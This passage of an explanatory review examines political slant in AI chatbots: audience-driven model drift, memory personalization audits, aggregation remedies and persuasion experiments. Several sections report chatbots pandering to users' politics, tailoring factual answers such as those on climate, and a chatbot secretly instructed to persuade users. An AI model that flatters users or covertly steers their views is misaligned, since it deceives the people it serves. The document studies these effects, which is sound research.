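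In this two-model version, small differences grow when η(0.4α − 1) is greater than λ, which here requires an α above 3. The model-choice experiment is consistent with an α of about 2 or about 4, depending on how far apart people thought the systems were, so we can't tell from it whether real differences would grow or fade. The full simulation also produced some plausible results in which differences grew and others in which they faded. Differences were more likely to grow when models responded strongly to feedback or users tended to stay with one model. They mostly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models or gave every model the same pooled feedback. A stronger pull towards the centre also reduced them.

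The spiral depends on users noticing political differences in the answers, and Törnberg and colleagues haven't shown that users would notice the ones their training produced. If people choose by brand, a model could still drift towards its audience, but the drift would stop. With the main settings, a model with a 90/10 audience, whose average position is 0.32, would settle at about 0.27. With a 60/40 audience, which is closer to what the model-choice experiment found, the average is 0.08 and the model would settle at about 0.07.

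### How much of this happens outside the laboratory?

No company has published evidence that its models have moved apart in this way. OpenAI disclosed that users' clicks made one model more sycophantic, so such feedback can affect a real product. But companies reveal little about how much weight they give it, and they may filter or balance it first. Grok's shift to the right isn't good evidence of the spiral, because Musk had publicly said he wanted to change its answers.

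The simulated users also reward answers for matching their own politics, which may be unrealistic. In the survey that tested equal approval, Americans liked balanced answers only slightly less than answers that took their side. On real chatbots, many feedback clicks are for answers about code or recipes. Feedback like this would make models diverge much less than they did in the 90/10 test.

The experiments used small open models, multiple-choice questions and a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Törnberg and colleagues describe their 90/10 split as a stress test, not an estimate of how divided today's audiences are. The test shows that a one-sided audience can change a model, and training settings can make that change large or very small.

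### One system, different answers

A company that wants to please both sides could instead teach a single model to treat them differently. Törnberg and colleagues tried this by giving models equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, labeled by the user's party. Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19 to 24 percent of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3 or 4 percent. This roughly reversed the first experiment, in which Qwen's copies moved furthest apart and Mistral's moved least. A model may tend to adapt in one way or the other, but there was only one run per model.

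The most realistic evidence comes from a study of people's own ChatGPT accounts. In the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project, a group at Princeton University, recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's account to ask ChatGPT about candidates, the Trump administration, voting and local election news. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers repeated the questions to measure how much answers differ when the memory setting stays the same.

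Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to 3 (favouring Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory. Turning memory on moved answers towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, that shift would move a typical answer from the 50th to the 54th percentile. The answers given to a Democrat and a Republican would differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, which neither would be likely to notice in a single conversation.

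The average may hide larger changes. In one example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote. The answer with memory off scored 0, while the one with memory on scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. But only two of the 576 answers about voting made an outright recommendation, both with memory on.

The slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasized, because the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Answers with memory on were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project, as quoted by Nieman Lab. The comparison may understate the total effect of personalization, since ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

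These results are preliminary. When the Algorithms+Elections Project republished them on 18 November, it still warned that the numbers might change. The study also covers one company's product over four days, and people who let researchers ask questions through their accounts may not be typical users.

### Scripted users and larger effects

Scripted users let researchers control exactly what a system is told about a person. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (September 2026), Joan Timoneda of Purdue University ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. In the conversations about abortion, a user chatted about their views for several messages, asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The five kinds of user ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal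 in all cases), leaving out any that took no position.

| System | Answers that took no position | Number of answers scored | Shift towards the user's side, per step between kinds of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 649 | 0.79 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 65 | 0.30 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 122 | 0.73 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 178 | 1.53 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 135 | 0.43 points |
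| Gemma 4 (Google's open model) | 100% | 0 | none scored |

GPT usually answered, and the average score of its answers ranged from 4.8 to 8.4 depending on the user. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. The shifts for Claude, Grok and Mistral are less certain because they rest on few answers.

Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it lays out both sides without choosing one. Many people would call that answer neutral, and OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models for something like it. Equal treatment matters more than the label, and the figures for Claude show that it didn't treat everyone the same.

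A model could also give a neutral answer to the final question after already agreeing with the user, which a test that recorded only the final answer would miss. DeepSeek and Mistral had been agreeing with users before they asked that question. Their replies to the user's last statement of opinion averaged 2.9 and 3.7 for strong conservatives, and 6.9 and 8.3 for strong liberals.

All six systems adapted to users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, so those that held back from adapting on abortion were capable of it. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, most systems gave sceptics almost the same answer as everyone else. But on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok's average fell from 9.6 for a user who had revealed nothing to 6.8 for a strong sceptic. Gemma took no position in about half of its answers to sceptics.

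The audit also shows that an update can change who gets which answer without changing the average much. Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, counting answers without a position as 5, but only Grok 3 adapted to liberals as well as conservatives. Grok 3 is no longer available, and the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved conversations with it in February.

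In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok by having another AI play the users. It took on five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and argued with the chatbots about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming its ideology. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's original view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations.

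The models adapted much less on some factual questions. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave a clear no to more than 85 percent of liberal and centrist users but to only about 60 to 70 percent of the most conservative ones. It said no to practically everyone who asked whether vaccines do more harm than good. The tailoring also extended beyond political discussion to book recommendations, where 98 percent of Grok's recommendations of the left-wing writer Naomi Klein went to the most left-wing identity.

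Bisbee and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most people do. They also searched 7,674 real political conversations with older ChatGPT models and found that the models tended to use the same partisan terms as the user. This is weaker evidence of pandering, because anyone asked about "illegal immigrants" may repeat the phrase just to answer the question.

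### Why the audits disagree about size

The audits gave the systems very different amounts of political information. The simulated users in *AI Pandering* argued for their views over many messages. The Princeton participants asked ordinary questions, so ChatGPT had only what was already stored in its memory, which may have included nothing political about some of them.

What ChatGPT remembers can be hard to predict. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) repeated four political statements to it up to ten times, and it saved none of them. For the Democratic user, it saved a view on abortion only after an eight-message discussion, but then saved one-line statements on diversity programmes and gun control at once. In this small test, its answers on other subjects then mentioned "economy" and "local" more for the Republican user, and "democracy" and "global"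 more for the Democratic one.

Even one explicit line in a model's memory can change which sources it cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models the same search results about the midterms and changed only a short note about the user. A note that the user preferred a particular publisher raised the chance that the publisher was among the first three sources cited by 33 to 39 percentage points, which may be just what the user wants. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points, which is harder to defend as good service. The Princeton researchers found no substantial change in sources, possibly because few real users had such a clear note stored about them.

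*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes adapting to a person's stated opinion from adapting to their identity. Adapting to identity requires a stereotype of what such people think. If a system is told only a person's party, a Republican who supports abortion rights could get an answer tailored to opinions they don't hold.

### Which slant is easier to find?

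Anyone can open a new account to test whether a company's model has moved towards its audience, compare it with a rival's model, and publish the results. Personalization is much harder to check from outside because a new account has no history to adapt to. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models may adapt even to a presumed researcher, which is another reason to test from real accounts.

Personalization is in one respect easier to undo than drift in the model itself. A user can turn off memory, ask for the other side or start again elsewhere, but can't retrain the model.

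The two processes could also work against each other. If tailored answers keep people from leaving for partisan rivals, each company's audience would stay more mixed. But people might choose a system for its reputation and then get answers tailored even more closely to their politics. Nobody has followed users long enough to find out which is more common.

### Proposed remedies

Some remedies apply to individual conversations. MIT researcher Cen told Fortune (2025) that a chatbot could start with a fairly generic political answer and let the conversation develop from there. La Banca (2026), reporting on a Brazilian study of models that mirror users' politics, passes on a researcher's advice to ask for more balanced responses. This advice helps people who suspect a slant, but people who get a pleasant and reasonable answer have little reason to ask for another.

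Outside audits would put less of the burden on users. Timoneda wants companies to report how many users get an answer on a contested subject, whether this depends on their politics, how far the answers shift, and what the system conveys when it declines to take a position. Companies would repeat the test for every release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published tests vary the slant of the question but don't give the model information about the user over several messages, so they could miss much of what Timoneda found.

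Hagar offers free software for controlled tests of memory, instructions and search results. Researchers can use it to isolate a cause, but it can't reproduce a company's hidden memory system. Studies of real accounts, such as Princeton's, examine the actual product but can't identify which part of it produced the slant.

Pooling feedback addresses the spiral more directly, but if 90 percent of a company's users are Republicans, the pooled feedback will still come mostly from Republicans. The company could adjust for this by weighting the ratings. With 900 ratings from Republicans and 100 from Democrats, counting each Democratic rating nine times as much as each Republican one would give the parties equal weight. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes a broader version, which selects or weights feedback to match a demographically representative panel.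 But the weighted ratings may still not reflect the views of Democrats in general, because Democrats who choose a chatbot popular with Republicans may be unusual.

Törnberg and colleagues suggest that companies could instead share a reference set of feedback or agree on common tests, and that public-interest organisations could collect feedback. They expect companies to resist, because their data is valuable and they want their products to stand out. They think governments may need to set standards that let companies cooperate without exchanging users' private data.

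### Whose preferences count?

Pooling can make models resemble one another without making them neutral. Disagreement between the two copies fell to 3.8 percent, but two copies with the same slant would also agree. Törnberg and colleagues accept that pooling only moves the political question to whose preferences define the shared target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that pooling ratings from the contractors who now rate many answers doesn't produce society's preferences unless those contractors are representative.

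Even with a perfect sample of the public, somebody has to choose how to combine people's views. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that standard preference training settles disagreements between raters only implicitly. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this training works like a Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points based on where each voter ranks it.

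Suppose 55 people support a tax and 45 oppose it, and each person ranks three answers: a pro-tax answer, an anti-tax answer and a balanced one. A first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. If everyone ranks their own side first and the balanced answer second, the pro-tax answer gets 110 points, the balanced one 100 and the anti-tax one 90. A chatbot trained on the pooled rankings would learn to argue for the tax. Now suppose the 45 opponents prefer the balanced answer to the anti-tax one. The balanced answer then wins with 145 points, although 55 people still prefer the pro-tax answer.

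*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys other ways to handle such disagreements openly. Equal approval is another option, though somebody would still have to decide who counts as a side. An organised group could also manipulate any known rule by submitting ratings designed to move the result.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) rejects pooling preferences altogether. It argues that averaging suppresses minority views and gives someone with unusual preferences about several things a model that suits them badly in every respect. The argument is strong for tone, length and level of detail, where one person's choice doesn't harm anyone else. Applied to politics, it supports much the same behaviour that the audits treat as a problem.

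A company could personalize style and keep political substance the same for everyone, which is roughly what OpenAI says it aims to do. The Princeton results suggest that ChatGPT doesn't fully separate the two, since the slant appeared in what its answers emphasised. If someone has told a chatbot that they worry about prescription drug prices, an answer about the Senate race focused on drug prices is more useful to them, but it may also favour one candidate.

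## How much does a slanted adviser change people's views?

The choice of chatbot matters little if none of them changes people's views. In experiments, opinions have shifted a lot after a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argues its case, but very little after eight weeks of using a secretly slanted one, partly because politics seldom comes up in ordinary use.

### How many people ask AI about politics?

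Estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8 to 40 percent, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. In a country of about 270 million adults, that is roughly 22 million to 108 million people.

The low figure comes from Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a Pew Research Center report on a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, three weeks before the midterms. The high figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The Princeton researchers attribute the gap to how pollsters ask the question. Pew's figure covers only chatbots and only the 2026 elections, so it leaves out anyone who asked about an earlier election or read an AI summary above their search results. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports on voters' plans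 instead, with 15 percent expecting to seek information from chatbots before voting.

Question wording can change the result a great deal, even between surveys by the same organisation. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that in August 2025, 2 percent of adults said they often got news from chatbots, 7 percent said sometimes and 16 percent said rarely. The audience for chatbot news was 2, 9 or 25 percent of adults, depending on which of these groups are included. Six months later, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 13 percent said yes when Pew asked whether they used chatbots to get news. Chatbot use had been growing, so the drop from 25 percent probably reflects the simpler yes-or-no question.

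Gottfried and colleagues also found that 60 percent of adults read AI summaries in search results. Those people could pick up a slant without choosing a chatbot. Among chatbots, ChatGPT reached 44 percent of adults, Gemini 24 percent, Grok 8 percent and Claude 6 percent. So even if every Grok user had picked it for its politics, they would be a small part of the public.

### Talking to a slanted chatbot

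Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it liberal for some people, conservative for others and neutral for the rest. The researchers didn't tell participants that the model might be biased.

In the first task, people gave their opinions on two obscure subjects, asked the chatbot about them, and then gave their opinions again. Conservatives tend to support one of the subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. Liberals tend to support the other, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, which restricts trade in illegally taken wildlife. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and 81 percent of opening questions only asked what the subject was.

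The chatbots moved people even against their own party's usual position. On the conservative subjects, compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative chatbot multiplied Democrats' odds of a larger shift to the right by about 2.7, and the liberal chatbot multiplied Republicans' odds of a larger shift to the left by about 2.2. On the liberal subjects, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger shift to the right in both parties. Part of that effect arose because the supposedly neutral chatbot used as the baseline had moved both parties to the left.

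In the second task, each person played a mayor dividing money among four services. They sent a first budget to the chatbot, discussed it and then submitted a final one. The average changes, in percentage points of the budget, were largest when the chatbot opposed the person's party:

| Participants and chatbot | Public safety | Veterans | Education | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | +3.0 | +5.5 | −5.7 | −2.7 |
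| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | −6.6 | −1.8 | +5.0 | +3.4 |

Both groups moved about 8 percent of the budget towards the other party's priorities. The two chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques, but the conservative one stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed equality and vulnerable residents. Nearly half the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion on the budget.

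In the study by Fisher and colleagues, Republicans barely changed their views when the conservative chatbot discussed conservative subjects, probably because they already agreed with it. A chatbot that someone picks for its politics may often have little scope to change their views for the same reason. The study's figures don't support its claim that people whose chatbot shared their politics shifted even more strongly.

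About 54 percent of the people who had a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and the chatbot influenced them about as much as it influenced those who didn't. But only about 50 people in each party noticed the slant, too few to detect a modest protective effect from noticing, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people seemed somewhat less affected, but only on a few of the measures.

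The experiment measured participants' opinions immediately after required conversations about subjects most of them had hardly thought about. Aldahoul and colleagues also found that people moved towards a chatbot's position after discussing an issue with it. Neither result shows how often people have such conversations without being asked to.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting much closer to everyday life. They built a chatbot app with web search and voice features, running on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks to get used to the app, 3,160 people entered the experiment. The researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week on any topic.

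One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view, as in a typical laboratory study.

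| | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a five-point scale | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 0.05 points | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 points | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and no survey during the eight weeks showed a clear effect. The researchers chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, so they would expect opinions to change even less on abortion or in a hard-fought election.

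Velez and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how few opportunities the chatbot had to argue. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home screen. Even so, 40 percent of the covert group never saw the subject mentioned, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

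But lack of opportunity to argue doesn't fully explain the slanted chatbot's small effect. Having that chatbot made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the argument for its assigned side. If it affected only the people who heard the argument because of it, its average effect on them was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with few, but were no more persuaded.

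The arguments in the covert group were weak, since a passing remark is easy to ignore. Sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation in that group, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards. In a separate test during the first four weeks, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it. Compared with a balanced chatbot, this one shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

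A company that tried harder to change people's views would risk being caught. People in the covert group rated the app as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they used it as much as everyone else during the study.

Still, this was a test of secret propaganda on one subject. A partisan assistant could wait for a political question and slant the answer, without having to steer a conversation about holiday plans towards basic income. Such questions are uncommon but not negligible. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and 5.75 percent were about politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 political ones a year, including two or three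 about elections. People who pick an assistant for its politics would presumably have more.

### When people expect bias

A chatbot's reputation also affects how much it persuades. In an experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked 2,144 Americans about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant then discussed one belief they held with an OpenAI model instructed to change their mind without making anything up.

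Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The strongest version of this message added facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It also showed Republicans a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, and showed Democrats one of him with Donald Trump.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, with the strongest warning. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. A general warning that AI systems can be biased made almost no difference, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that the chatbot was on the other side.

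The warned participants wrote more and argued back more, and afterwards they were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions. An AI's partisan reputation could therefore make people avoid conversations that might correct them.

This seems to conflict with the finding that people who noticed a slant were just as easily influenced. The later experiment is better evidence on that question because it was much larger and the researchers randomly chose who got a warning. The two also tested different things, since someone can notice that a chatbot talks a lot about veterans without thinking of it as an opponent.

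If people choose an AI by its slant, each system will probably persuade its own side more easily than the other. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only half of this, since nobody in their experiment read that ChatGPT favoured their own party. If people trust a chatbot more when it shares their slant, a conservative chatbot could be the best one to convince conservatives that a particular tax cut will lose money, or that it won't. The outcome depends on whether the chatbot contradicts the people who chose it, which sycophancy makes less likely.

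### A simulation of Grok and its rivals

A chatbot can have a slant and still make some of its users more moderate. In 2026 the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch had leading chatbots discuss 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users. Half the simulated users had political views based on real Americans' answers, and the other half gave the chatbots no political background. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Grok nudged most users to the right, while OpenAI's GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged most users to the left by similar amounts. All of them drew users at both extremes towards the centre.

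Both results would follow if every conversation moved a user a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's position. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), a chatbot at −0.2 would move a centrist left from 0 to −0.02. It would also move a user at −1 to −0.92 and a user at 1 to 0.88, shrinking the gap between them from 2 to 1.80.

Suppose the user on the far right chooses a different chatbot, at 0.2. That person moves to 0.92, and the gap shrinks to 1.84, almost as much as before. But two centrists who start in the same place and pick different chatbots end up 0.04 apart. If this is roughly right, people who choose mildly slanted chatbots that match their politics would move slightly apart if they were moderates and closer together if they were extremists. Anyone who chose a chatbot more extreme than themselves would become more extreme.

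But the users were simulated, and another program's reaction to an argument is weak evidence of how a person would react. Such a test gives little support to Burn-Murdoch's conclusion that AI may counteract the polarising effects of social media. A critique in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable". The chatbots have also changed since then, and the pull toward the centre would weaken if a company moved its model further from it.

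### Is a chatbot more persuasive than Fox News?

Partisan television gives some idea of what years of exposure to a slanted source can do. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 led 3 to 8 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. That effect looks larger than the one-point shift from eight weeks of covert persuasion but far smaller than the 21-point shift from one open conversation.

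Neither comparison is fair, because the Fox estimate concerns real votes after up to four years of broadcasts, while both chatbot figures come from answers to a survey question about a policy that few people had thought much about. The 21 points were also measured within minutes, and people who change their answer after a conversation may well change it back before an election.

The one-point figure includes everyone who had the slanted chatbot, even those who never saw its arguments, whereas the Fox figure covers only viewers. Dividing by 0.51 again gives a shift of about 2 points among the people who did see the arguments. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to 7, which covers most of the Fox range, so we can't conclude from the field experiment that a slanted chatbot is less persuasive than a slanted television channel.

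There is also some evidence that television can influence viewers with opposing views. Fisher and colleagues cite a field experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (Kalla also worked on the eight-week study). Fox News viewers in the experiment learned from rival coverage and became more moderate. A conservative who used a liberal chatbot for a while might do the same, but only if its reputation didn't make them argue with everything it wrote.

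### Years of use, and people who chose the slant

Nobody has measured how much a slanted chatbot changes people's views over several years, and the total would depend on how quickly the effect fades. If every eight weeks added another 0.034 standard deviations and nothing faded, the change after five years would be about 1.1 standard deviations, which is enormous. If the effect faded as it did in the social media test, where 60 percent was left after three weeks, only about a quarter would survive each eight-week period, and the total would level off at about 0.05. Surveys during the field experiment showed no sign of the effect building up, which favours the lower figure, but eight weeks is a short time in which to detect a build-up.

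The other large gap in the evidence concerns people who choose the slant themselves. Fisher and colleagues assigned chatbots at random, and Velez and colleagues used chatbots that argued against people's existing views. A conservative who picks an assistant for its conservative slant will mostly hear arguments they agree with. The assistant might hardly change their opinions on familiar issues, but it could give them an opinion on a new one, make them more certain, or keep them from hearing the best case for the other side. Comparing Grok's users with Claude's wouldn't settle this, because the two groups differed before they started using the assistants.

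An experiment could deal with that problem by asking people whether they want a liberal, conservative or balanced assistant. Researchers would give half of them the one they asked for and assign the rest at random. Among people who wanted a conservative assistant, they could compare those who got one with those who got a balanced one. To test Hall's claim that choice lowers the stakes, they would have to follow both groups for years and measure hostility towards the other party as well as opinions on policy.
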